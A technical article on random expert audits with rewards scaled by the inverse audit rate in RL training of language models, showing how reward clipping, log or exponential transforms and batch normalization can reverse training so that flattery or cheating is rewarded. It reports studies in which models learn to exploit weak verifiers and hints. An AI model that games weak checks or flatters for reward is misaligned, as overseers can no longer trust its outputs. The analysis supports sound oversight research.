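# Why rewards that are correct on average can still mistrain a model: random expert checks under practical reinforcement learning

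## Random expert checks and the argument that they leave the average update unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program gives that output a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. Developers of large language models use it after the first phase of training on text. The scores have to be cheap to produce because training needs so many of them. Even the small experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, need scores for 256 responses at every training step. Developers therefore mostly rely on automatic tests or on a second model that acts as a judge.

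A score that is easy to compute can fail to measure whether a model has done the task correctly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, and rewarded it through a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that when a check accepts every correct answer, the complete record of training (prompts, outputs, verdicts, parameters, gradients) has the same probability distribution whether or not any accepted answer is wrong. Closer study of the training data would therefore not have exposed the problem without outside information about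 which answers were correct.

A trusted expert can supply correct rewards, but only for a few outputs. One plan is to pick those outputs at random. An audit is a random expert check of one output, and the audit rate, p, is the probability that a given output is audited. If p is 1%, the trainer multiplies the expert's reward by 100 at each audit to make up for the 99% of outputs that the expert never sees. On average, the rewards then equal those of a run in which the expert checks every output, and training pushes the parameters in the same average direction. This is the expectation argument. Its algebra is correct, but it may not describe training in practice, because it rests on premises that standard training code may break at several points.

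### From rare human feedback to scaled rewards

Much of the thinking about rare checks goes back to blog posts that Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, wrote in 2015 and 2016. In *Human in the counterfactual loop* he imagined an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a human. Either way, it acts on a prediction of the feedback that the human would eventually give after a toss of heads. The rare consultations give the predictor something concrete to predict, and the system doesn't multiply the human's verdict by 100,000 to make up for their rarity.

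The scheme is attractive because checks that are rare can be thorough. Christiano told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that people can convey what they want by examining one small decision at length, which they could never do for every decision. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, on the website Arbital, he treated rare and expensive oversight as necessary for most of his other proposals, including a second AI that searches for flaws in the first one's work. The checks also have to continue throughout training. Labeled photographs can be reused from one image classifier to the next, but as he explained in *Efficient feedback*, a rating of a system's own answers is specific to that system, and as the system changes it produces new answers that need new ratings.

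*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to a wider machine learning audience, in a passage that draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, a coauthor. It describes "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the learner's performance counts on every episode (one complete attempt at a task), but it sees its reward on only a small fraction of them. The fraction may be a random sample, or the learner may request the rewards that would teach it most. A baseline is to ignore the unlabeled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. Amodei and colleagues expected this to be very slow and hoped to do better, chiefly by training a predictor of the reward. As a first test, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human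 Preferences* (2017) reported success on Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. That feedback was also used to train a model, in this case of human judgment.

Dividing an observation by the probability of making it comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson published the method in 1952. Jeremy Bentham gave a similar rule for punishments in 1789, when he wrote that a punishment must grow in proportion as it becomes less certain. William Saunders quotes him in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, and proposes that when a rare check exposes a forbidden action, the learning agent should receive a negative reward inversely proportional to the probability of detection. His scheme works by deterrence, and he assumes that the agent correctly models the rewards it faces. The statistical method doesn't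 need this assumption, because dividing by the probability corrects the trainer's estimate of the average reward whether or not the model knows about audits.

### The policy gradient

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x with output y, and R for the reward. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, averaged over prompts and over the outputs that the policy samples. The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction in parameter space along which J rises fastest, and there is a convenient formula for it:

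∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E[ ] stands for an average over the random draws. The derivation is short. For one prompt, J is the sum over all possible outputs of π(y | x) · R. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the gradient of the sum is again a sum weighted by π, which is to say an average over the policy's own outputs. An average can be estimated from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, draws a batch of N outputs and computes

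ĝ = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The trainer then moves the parameters a small step along ĝ. For each output, ∇ log π is the direction that makes that output more probable, and the reward determines how far to move along it and whether to move forwards or backwards.

Practitioners usually subtract a reference value b, the baseline, from the reward and call the difference R − b the advantage. If b does not depend on the output being scored, subtracting it does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero, and so does b ∇ log π. The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimates are, often by a lot.

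Production code adds several operations to the basic policy-gradient update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuses each batch for several updates and clips the probability ratio, which is an output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others, usually by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Adam, a widely used optimizer, computes a separate step size for each parameter from running averages of past gradients and their squares.

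### Why the scaled reward is unbiased

Take one prompt and one output, and let r be the reward that the expert would give. Let A be 1 if the expert audits the output, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The scaled audit reward is

S = A · r / p

S equals r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average is p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r. This makes S an unbiased estimate of r, meaning that its average over the random draws equals r. Any single value of S is badly off, since it is either zero or, at p = 0.01, a hundred times too large.

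The gradient follows by averaging in two stages. Hold the output fixed and average over the coin flip first. The factor ∇ log π depends on the prompt, the output and the parameters, none of which the flip affects, so it can be taken outside this inner average:

E[ S · ∇ log π ] = E[ E[ S | x, y ] · ∇ log π ] = E[ r · ∇ log π ]

On the right stands the policy gradient for a run in which the expert checks every output.

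The argument still holds if every output also receives a judge score s, a cheap automatic reward, because the total s + S averages s + r. A designer who wants the expert's verdict to replace the judge score, instead of adding to it, can use the reward s + A · (r − s)/p, which averages r. Li and colleagues study this second form. In one of their environments, a response that passes a weak test earns 1.2, a response that passes by cheating should earn −0.8, and the audit rate is 0.28, so a cheating response caught by the stronger check receives 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.94. They also extend the proof to a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The group mean depends on the random audits, but only through a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An expert can therefore audit whole groups or scattered single responses.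 As long as each response has the same chance of an audit and the same correction, the average gradient is identical and only the noise differs.

There is a great deal of noise. S² equals r²/p² with probability p, so its average is r²/p, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance for a fixed output:

Var(S) = r²/p − r² = r²(1 − p)/p

This variance is zero at p = 1 and 99r² at p = 0.01, where the standard deviation is almost ten times the size of the reward that S estimates. Moya and colleagues likewise find that weighting audits by the inverse of a known audit probability gives an unbiased estimate, and that the weights become large when the probability is small.

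### A flattering answer and a plain one

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt in two ways. A judge always gives the flattering answer a score of +0.1, but an expert would give it a reward of −1. Both would give the plain answer 0. The audit rate is 0.01.

A plain answer earns 0 whether or not the expert checks it. A flattering answer earns 0.1 in the 99% of cases where the expert doesn't check it, and 0.1 − 100 = −99.9 in the 1% where the expert does. Its average reward is 0.99 · 0.1 + 0.01 · (−99.9) = −0.9, the same as under full checking.

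If the policy has a single parameter θ and flatters with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), then ∇ log π is 1 − q for the flattering answer and −q for the plain one, and the average policy gradient is −0.9 · q(1 − q). At q = 0.5 this is −0.225, which pushes the policy away from flattery. The judge score alone would give +0.025, a small push towards it, so the audits reverse the average direction of training. Half of the individual samples, however, are plain answers and contribute zero. Nearly all the others are flattering answers without an audit, and each contributes +0.05. The correction comes entirely from the one sample in 200 that is a flattering answer with an audit, which contributes −49.95.

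In a batch with 100 flattering answers, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that none of them is audited. Flattery then earns +0.1 every time, and the update favors it. If exactly one answer is audited, the batch average is −0.9, which matches the true average. If two are audited, it is −1.9. To get a standard error a tenth the size of the true average, the trainer would need about 12,200 flattering answers, all sampled while the policy stays roughly the same.

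### The six premises

The proof concerns the average of one gradient estimate at one setting of the parameters. To conclude that training on scaled audit rewards is equivalent, on average, to training with every output checked, one has to grant all of the following:

1. The trainer knows the audit probability, and it hides no dependence on the output.
2. The reward enters the gradient estimate linearly.
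3. Whatever else multiplies the reward does not depend on the same coin flip.
4. The parameter change is linear in the gradient estimate.
5. Steps are small enough for many audits to average out before the policy moves.
6. Optimizing the right expected objective yields the right model.

Dividing by p makes up for the rarity of audits only if p is the true audit rate for that output. If an expert tends to skip long answers, and flattering answers are long, flattering answers might be audited at a rate of 0.1% while the trainer still divides by 0.01. The expert's −1 then contributes only −0.1 on average, which exactly cancels the judge's +0.1, so training no longer tends to discourage flattery. The rate can vary between outputs if the trainer divides by the correct rate for each one, and the proof by Li and colleagues allows for this. The rate must be above zero for every output, because no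 multiplier can recover a verdict that the expert had no chance of giving. The policy must also be unable to predict the coin flip that decides whether an output is audited, a condition that Christiano had already attached to his predictor. The simplest way to meet this condition is to flip the coin after the output exists.

An expert who checks can still miss the fault, so what matters then is the probability of detection, which is harder to know. Saunders noticed that when a learner is unsure which actions the overseer will count as forbidden, his penalty gives it a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they were forbidden. He suggested dividing the penalty by a lower bound on the detection probability. This still deters the learner from actions it knows to be forbidden, but only partly removes the distortion.

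Linearity matters because applying a linear function to an average gives the same result as averaging the function's values. For a nonlinear function, the two results generally differ. In the flattery example, the average reward stays negative only while the expert's scaled penalty is larger than 10. Any transformation that shrinks the penalty of 100 more than tenfold and leaves the reward of 0.1 unchanged therefore makes the average reward positive, which encourages flattery instead of deterring it.

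Multipliers cause a different problem. The proof took ∇ log π out of the inner average because the coin flip does not affect it, but the coin flip can affect a multiplier. If the trainer also divides by a measure of spread in the batch's rewards, that measure is large when an audit has occurred, so the division shrinks the rare penalty far more than the usual +0.1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and Li and colleagues show that this breaks their result.

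Plain gradient ascent adds a fixed multiple of the gradient estimate ĝ to the parameters, so if ĝ is unbiased, the average step is also correct. Li and colleagues point out that this no longer follows under gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient estimate longer than a set length, or under adaptive optimizers such as Adam, because both respond nonlinearly to the gradient.

The next batch comes from the updated policy, which may differ greatly from the previous one if the step was large. Suppose the two answers are instead a good one that deserves +1 from the expert and a better one that deserves +2, with no judge score, and the policy is equally likely to produce either. If the first audit happens to fall on the worse answer, the reward is +100. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of a single output, that one update raises the probability of the worse answer from 50% to more than 99%,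 even though the step was unbiased. The policy will then seldom produce the better answer for the expert to see. With a step size a thousand times smaller, the same audit would hardly have changed the probabilities, and later audits could have outweighed it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the noise itself does harm. Li and colleagues tested a correction that adjusts the advantages of audited groups and, on a fixed batch, matches the gradient of a full audit in expectation. On arithmetic puzzles, with an audit rate of 0.28, models trained with this correction scored 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower on held-out problems than those trained with a deliberately biased but less noisy selection of audits. The gap appeared in all three random seeds. Models trained with a full audit scored within about two points of those trained with the biased selection, so the full-audit gradient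 that the correction targets does not explain the gap. However, these runs used PPO-style clipping, and Li and colleagues say they have not identified which part of the randomness hurts, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of step size.

The sixth premise has less to do with sampling, because an expert with blind spots would reward outputs that exploit them even when checking every output. Christiano wrote of his own scheme that, given a strong predictor, any failure is either the predictor's or one that would have occurred with a human overseeing every decision. A second gap is that many networks can earn the same expected reward on the training prompts but behave differently on new ones, and a proof about the average gradient does not show which of them a particular run will reach.

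## Reward clipping and other nonlinear transforms of the reward

Many training programs limit the size of a reward before they use it. Clipping rewards to ±10, for instance, replaces every reward above 10 with 10 and every reward below −10 with −10. This interferes with the audit scheme, which depends on a few very large rewards. In the flattery example, where a flattering answer earns 0.1 without an audit and −99.9 with one, clipping at ±10 removes about 90% of the penalty.

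### The average of a transformed reward

Suppose the trainer passes each reward X through some function f before computing the gradient. On average, REINFORCE then follows

E[ f(X) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

which is the exact gradient of the expected value of f(X). The estimate is still unbiased, but for a different objective. Let m be the reward that an output would earn if the expert checked everything. Full checking would pass m through the same function and use f(m), so the expectation argument now needs the average of f(X) to equal f(m), when all it has established is that X averages m.

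If f is a straight line, f(x) = ax + c, and X has average m, then the average of f(X) is am + c, which equals f(m). The constant c acts like a baseline and drops out of the average gradient, and a fixed positive a has the same effect as changing the step size. For curved functions, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. If f curves upwards, the average of f(X) is at least f(m), and if it curves downwards, the average is at most f(m). An upward-curving f never dips below its tangent at m, so if the tangent has slope k, f(X) ≥ f(m) + k(X − m). Since X − m averages zero, averaging both sides gives E[f(X)] ≥ f(m).

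When rewards can go past both bounds of a clip, Jensen's inequality doesn't show whether clipping raises or lowers the average, because the clip function bends upwards at its lower bound and downwards at its upper bound. The average clipped reward equals the unclipped average m, plus the average amount cut off below the lower bound, minus the average amount cut off above the upper bound. For a flattering answer under a clip at ±10, the clip cuts 89.9 from a penalty that occurs 1% of the time, so the average is −0.9 + 0.899 = −0.001.

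### Smaller updates, reversed updates and lost verdicts

In the two-answer example, the average gradient equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the two answers' average transformed rewards. The plain answer has a reward of 0 with or without a clip, so training discourages flattery exactly when the flattering answer's average transformed reward is negative.

| Clip applied to the total reward | Reward of an audited flattering answer | Average reward for flattery | Average effect of training |
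|---|---|---|---|
| none, or ±100 | −99.9 | −0.9 | discourages flattery |
| ±50 | −50 | −0.401 | discourages it less than half as strongly |
| ±10 | −10 | −0.001 | hardly discourages it |
| ±5 | −5 | +0.049 | encourages it |
| ±1 | −1 | +0.089 | encourages it |

If the expert checked every answer, a flattering answer would always earn −0.9, and none of the clips in the table would change that reward. A clip that is harmless under full checking can therefore reverse the training in a run with audits.

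The mildest damage is a smaller update in the same direction, as with the clip at ±50. With two answers and one parameter, that amounts to a lower learning rate. But a language model trains on many prompts at once, and the clip shrinks the penalty by different factors on different prompts, so the combined update can still change direction. The clip at ±10 also keeps the right sign, but it makes the average much harder to distinguish from the noise, because it reduces the noise about tenfold and the average 900-fold. To get a standard error a tenth the size of the average, the trainer would now need about 101 million flattering answers instead of 12,200.

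With the clip at ±5 the direction reverses. More audits would only make the trainer surer of the wrong answer.

Clipping can also give two different verdicts the same reward. In the earlier example, the good answer and the better one earn 100 and 200 when audited and 0 otherwise. Clipping at ±10 reduces both audited rewards to 10, so both answers average 0.1 and the average gradient is exactly zero. On average, training then doesn't favor the better answer, however many audits the expert carries out.

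The point at which the sign flips has a simple formula. Let the judge give an answer a positive score s, let the expert's penalty be c, and let the clip bound B be larger than s but small enough to cut the audited reward. The average clipped reward is

(1 − p) · s − p · B

which is negative only if

B > s · (1 − p) / p

With s = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the bound B has to exceed 9.9. The expert's penalty c does not appear in the formula, so if flattery persists, doubling the penalty has no effect. Raising the audit rate p does help. The condition is equivalent to p > s/(s + B), which requires auditing about 2% of outputs with a clip at ±5 and about 9% with a clip at ±1. If the clip is too tight, training also discourages good answers that the judge marks down and the expert would praise, by the same arithmetic with the signs reversed.

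### Logarithms and exponentials

A logarithm avoids the loss of information, because it compresses large rewards but keeps different verdicts different, yet the average is still wrong. Suppose the trainer replaces a positive reward x with ln(1 + x) and a negative reward −x with −ln(1 + x). The judge's 0.1 becomes 0.095 and the audited −99.9 becomes −4.61, so flattery averages +0.048, almost the same as with a clip at ±5. Any transform that grows more slowly than in proportion to the reward will give flattery a positive average once audits are rare enough. As p falls, the scaled penalty grows like 1/p, but the transformed penalty grows more slowly, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero while the judge's contribution stays the same.

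Weighting samples by an exponential of the reward causes the opposite error. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, trains a policy to imitate its own sampled outputs, weighting each one by an exponential of its advantage. Suppose the weight is exp(reward/10) and only the expert gives rewards. An output that deserves +1 should get a weight of exp(0.1), or about 1.1. With an audit rate of 1%, the output gets a reward of 0 and a weight of 1 when the expert doesn't check it, and a reward of 100 and a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, when the expert does. The average weight is about 221, the same as for a guaranteed reward of 54.

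An inflated weight can put outputs in the wrong order. Suppose a judge's score is added to the expert's. The judge gives this output 0, and another output gets 3 from the judge and 0 from the expert. The second output has the higher total reward and always gets a weight of exp(0.3), about 1.35, but the first output's average weight is more than 160 times as large. Exponential weighting also nearly ignores rare penalties. An output that deserves −1 should have a weight of 0.90, but its average weight under audits is 0.99, because a weight cannot fall below zero and the 99% of cases without an audit contribute 1 each.

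### Fixed clipping in Atari agents

Fixed reward clipping became standard in research on Atari video games, where maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a DeepMind team trained the same network design on seven games with the same settings, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the error signals and let them use the same learning rate for every game. They warned that it might hurt performance, since the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. The 2015 version of their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which gives the same result in Atari because scores change by whole points.

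The 2013 rule does worse in the flattery example. It turns the judge's 0.1 into 1 and the audited −99.9 into −1, so flattery's average reward is +0.98. If every output were checked, the same rule would give flattery −1.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent with clipped rewards learns to maximize how often it is rewarded instead of how much. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as a pellet. They replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that continually rescales the values the network has to predict, and the resulting agent learned to hunt ghosts. Clipping made no difference in Pong, where all rewards are already between −1 and 1.

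Their criticism applies with special force to audits, because a rule that counts rewards and ignores their size cancels the division by p.

Clipping sometimes led to higher scores. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and move to the next level, which earns many points at once. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to shortsightedness, since both agents optimized only for rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. Over 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32, and the median difference was only 0.4%. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping does so well on Atari because collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many of the games. It is a bad strategy in an audit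 scheme, where a judge that rewards flattery supplies the frequent small rewards that clipping favors.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives reward clipping as an example of a handcrafted objective that makes learning easier but differs from the objective by which researchers judge the agent. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipping as a loss of observability, since rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent even when they follow from very different situations. Several later agents dropped the clip and compressed their predicted values with a nonlinear function. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described this as the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards at the time. Clipping is still used, for example in the experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*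 (2026), which clip Atari rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for training and report the raw scores.

### Clipping in language-model training

Open-source libraries for training language models have different clipping defaults. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists a setting that clips raw rewards before the library computes advantages, with a default range of −10 to 10. A developer who added the judge score to the scaled audit reward and kept this default would get the ±10 row of the table. The flip point in that example is 9.9, so a judge score of 0.102 instead of 0.1 would be enough to make training favor flattery. Hugging Face's TRL library offers the same kind of clip in its trainer for RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline. Its *RLOO Trainer* documentation gives the default as no clipping.

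OpenRLHF's default clipping range of ±10 is harmless at high audit rates. At an audit rate of 28%, Li and colleagues' correction gives a caught cheat a reward of −5.94, which is well inside that range. The reward would reach the bound only at audit rates below about 18%. A pilot experiment with frequent audits can therefore run without trouble on code that would distort the reward at an audit rate of 1%.

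OpenRLHF also has a filter that drops samples whose score falls outside a chosen range. The guide's main example turns it on with a range of 0 to 1, and its sample code returns the same number as both the reward and the score. If a developer used that code with the total reward, the filter would discard the flattering answers that the expert penalized and keep those that earned 0.1. This is worse than any clip in the table because the penalty disappears. The developer can avoid this by giving the filter a separate score that doesn't include the scaled audit reward.

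Training code may also apply similar limits inside the critic's loss, to the length of the gradient, or to rewards already divided by a running standard deviation. Turning off the reward clip does not remove these limits.

### When a clip is worth having

The strongest evidence for clipping is that it makes training more stable. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN-style agents on unclipped rewards, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so any single step size was far too small for some games and far too large for others. Clipping reduced that factor to just under ten thousand. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where a single agent played all 57 games, the baseline agent's median score was about 60% of human performance with clipping and close to zero without it. With Pop-Art, the agent reached 110% with clipping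 and 101% without, so most of the benefit came from controlling the scale of the rewards and did not depend on discarding their size.

Scaled audit rewards create the same risk of oversized steps. In the earlier example of a good and a better answer, clipping at ±10 would have limited the worse answer's probability after one audit to 62%, instead of more than 99%. A step size ten times smaller would also have done this, and because that change is linear, it would have preserved the average direction. However, the policy would also learn ten times more slowly from the judge. A developer might reasonably accept some bias to avoid that, especially since Li and colleagues got better models from a biased but less noisy selection of audits. In the flattery example, clipping is a poor choice because every bound tight enough to cut the penalty reduces the average by a larger factor than it reduces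 the noise.

Clipping also protects against faulty rewards. If a software error produces a reward of a million, or an expert types −10 instead of −1, that one sample can dominate an update. Two kinds of clip offer some protection without biasing the audits. The first sets the bound at or above the largest legitimate total reward. That total is at most the largest judge score plus the result of dividing the largest expert reward by the lowest audit rate, so ±101 is enough in the flattery example. This clip leaves correct rewards unchanged and reduces the million to 101. However, it reduces the mistyped verdict, which is −1,000 after division by the audit rate, only to −101.

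The other kind clips the expert's reward before dividing by p. If the trainer limits each verdict to between −1 and 1 and then multiplies by 100, the mistyped −10 becomes −1 and its scaled value is −100, which is correct. Two verdicts beyond the limit still become indistinguishable, as they would under full checking with the same limit. The average equals the one that full checking would give, because the division by p comes after the clipping.

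## Normalizing rewards across a batch or over time

A training program can divide rewards by a measure of how widely they vary, instead of limiting them to a fixed range. This scales every reward in a batch by the same factor, much like changing the step size. With audits, this scaling is not harmless, because the factor depends mainly on whether the batch contains an audited penalty, which can be about a thousand times larger than any other reward.

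### Whitening and running normalization

Batch whitening replaces each of a batch's N rewards with

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ_B + ε)

where R̄ is the mean of the N rewards, σ_B = √( (1/N) · Σ (Rⱼ − R̄)² ) is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some programs whiten the whole batch at once. Others whiten each minibatch separately, a minibatch being one of the portions into which they split the batch for successive updates. GRPO uses the same formula within the responses to a single prompt.

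Running normalization doesn't subtract a mean. It divides each reward by a standard deviation that the program keeps updating throughout training:

R̃ₜ = Rₜ / (σ_run + ε)

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found this step in the standard PPO code of the time, although the paper that introduced PPO barely described such details. The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling sum in which older rewards count for less. For a language model that receives one reward at the end of each response, the sum equals that reward if it restarts with each response. The code also clips rewards, usually to ±5 or ±10.

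### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The batch mean R̄ includes Rᵢ, so it isn't quite a baseline that ignores the output being scored. Separating out Rᵢ gives

Rᵢ − R̄ = (1 − 1/N) · Rᵢ − (1/N) · Σ Rⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

The rewards of the other outputs do not depend on output i, so they act as a baseline and drop out of the average gradient, which leaves

E[ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) ] = (1 − 1/N) · ∇J

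*GradAlign* (2026) derives the same factor for groups of responses to one prompt. With 64 responses, subtracting the mean shortens the average update by 1.6% without changing its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate would compensate.

Dividing by σ_B has no such simple correction, because σ_B depends on Rᵢ and therefore on whether the expert audited output i. This violates the third premise of the expectation argument. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, calculate how strong the dependence is. If rewards are independent with variance σ², and output i's reward lies a distance d from the true mean, the average of σ_B² is

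((N − 1)² / N²) · σ² + ((N − 1) / N²) · d²

The divisor thus grows with the reward it divides. For N = 64 and an audited penalty of about 100, the second term alone is about 154, which gives a standard deviation of 12.4. Without an audit, the rewards in the flattery example have a standard deviation of 0.05.

### A batch of 64 outputs

Suppose the policy in that example flatters half the time and the trainer whitens batches of 64 outputs. Each output has a 0.5% chance of being a flattering answer that the expert audits. The chance that a batch contains no such answer is 0.995^64, or about 73%.

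A typical batch has 32 flattering and 32 plain answers. If the expert audits none of the flattering ones, half the rewards are 0.1 and half are 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05. Whitening turns the rewards into +1 for flattering answers and −1 for plain ones. This gap of two standard deviations would be the same if the judge favored flattery by 0.001 instead of 0.1.

If the expert audits one flattering answer, the mean is −1.51 and the standard deviation 12.4. The audited answer's advantage is only about −7.9, while the other flattering answers get +0.130 and the plain ones +0.122. No value among N can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which here is √63, or about 7.94. Raising the expert's penalty would therefore hardly change the −7.9, so whitening cancels the division by p.

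The table gives the resulting gradient estimate for the policy's parameter θ. A positive number makes flattery more probable.

| Audited flattering answers in the batch | Share of batches | Advantage of each audited answer | Gradient, mean subtracted only | Gradient after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | none | +0.025 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 23% | −7.9 | −0.76 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 4% | −5.6 | −1.54 | −0.09 |
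| average over all batches | | | about −0.22 | about +0.34 |

Under random audits, the average gradient has the wrong sign, so training encourages flattery. If the expert checked everything, every flattering answer would earn −0.9, whitening would turn the rewards into −1 and +1, and the gradient would be −0.5, so the same code would discourage flattery.

*SeeUPO* (2026) defends batch-level normalization by arguing that it cannot change which policy is best, because every sample in the batch shares the same mean and standard deviation. This is true of a single batch, and whitening does preserve the sign in each row of the table. But training adds up the updates from many batches, and whitening multiplies those from batches without an audited flattering answer by 20 while dividing those from batches with one by about 12.

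### Larger batches

Hu and colleagues recommend normalizing over a large batch. They argue that with about 1,024 outputs the mean and standard deviation are almost constant, so the bias nearly disappears. This is roughly right in the flattery example. With 1,024 outputs, half of them flattering, the average whitened gradient is −0.028, compared with −0.032 if the trainer divided by the rewards' true standard deviation of 7.05. With 512 outputs the average is still positive, at +0.009.

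The problem returns at an audit rate of 0.1%. A batch of 1,024 then has a 60% chance of containing no audited flattering answer, and the average gradient is about +0.29. The result depends on the average number of audited faults per batch, N · p · q, where q is the share of outputs with a fault, so batch size alone is a poor guide. In the flattery example at a 1% audit rate, the average gradient changes sign when N · p · q is nearly 3, which corresponds to a batch of about 570 outputs.

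*ResT* (2025) gives the bias from using the batch's own statistics as order 1/N, under mild conditions on the rewards, and warns that this bias can matter in small batches. When audits are rare, the constant multiplying 1/N is also large. It is roughly proportional to 1/(pq), which is 200 in the flattery example.

Normalizing a large batch in small pieces can undo the advantage of its size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that many PPO programs normalize each minibatch separately and that the statistics of small minibatches are noisy. A developer who collects 1,024 outputs but whitens them 64 at a time gets the +0.34 in the table.

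### Divisors from earlier batches

A trainer can avoid the bias by computing the standard deviation before it draws the current batch. Call that number σ_old. Given everything that happened earlier, σ_old is a constant and comes out of the average:

E[ ĝ / σ_old | earlier batches ] = ∇J / σ_old

The expected next step points in the direction of the policy gradient, and past audits affect only its length. Subtracting a mean from earlier batches is equally safe, because that mean is an ordinary baseline.

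Unbiased steps can still be dangerously large. If the running standard deviation covers only recent batches and none of them contained an audited flattering answer, it falls to 0.05. Steps are then 141 times as long as with the true value of 7.05, and the next audited penalty enters the gradient as about −2,000. The chance of ten such batches of 64 in a row is about 4%. Without changing the average direction of a step, calculating the standard deviation over more batches makes this less likely, and a lower limit on the divisor, fixed in advance, prevents it.

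Many running normalizers include the current reward. The PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues describe adds each reward to the statistics before dividing it by the standard deviation. If the first audited flattering answer is the 50th output of the run, the standard deviation jumps to 14 before the division, and the penalty becomes −7.1. After many thousands of outputs, one more reward barely changes the statistics, so the bias fades. *DCPO* (2025), a method for language models, also accumulates the variance of rewards over past iterations and the current one. For Atari games, *Muesli* (2021) estimates the spread of its advantages with a moving average to support small batches.

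### The clip after running normalization

Once the running standard deviation has settled, there is a simple formula for the size of an audited reward. Ignore the judge score, and let the expert's reward have size 1 for a share q of outputs and be zero for the rest. The scaled audit reward then has size 1/p with probability pq and is zero otherwise, so its mean square is pq · (1/p²) = q/p. When pq is small, the square of the mean is negligible by comparison, and the standard deviation is about √(q/p). Dividing by it gives

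(1/p) / √(q/p) = 1 / √(pq)

A clip at 10 therefore cuts the reward whenever pq is below 0.01. At an audit rate of 1%, this is almost always true because q cannot exceed 1. At an audit rate of 28%, it is true only if fewer than about 3.6% of outputs have a non-zero expert reward. A clip at 5 cuts the reward whenever pq is below 0.04.

When half the answers are flattering, 1/√(pq) is 14.1, so clipping normalized rewards at 10 reduces the audited penalty by 29% and the average penalty for flattery by about a third. Clipping raw rewards at 10 almost eliminated the average penalty. The effect is much smaller here because 10 running standard deviations correspond to a raw reward of about 70.

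Clipping removes a larger share of the penalty as training makes flattery rarer. When flattery has fallen to 5% of outputs, an audited penalty is about 45 standard deviations, and clipping leaves only 14% of the average penalty. When flattery falls below about 1% of outputs, the average reward for it after clipping is positive, so training favors it again. If the running standard deviation keeps up with changes in the policy, flattery would tend to settle near 1% instead of disappearing. A standard deviation computed over the whole run responds more slowly, which delays the reversal.

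### Evidence from control tasks and language models

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with every combination of four implementation choices, including reward scaling, and tuned the learning rate for each combination. They got their highest scores only with reward scaling. Removing all of PPO's extra implementation details lowered its average reward on one walking task from 3,292 to 2,735. They didn't have enough computing power to include the reward clip in the full comparison, so their results don't show whether the clip itself helped.

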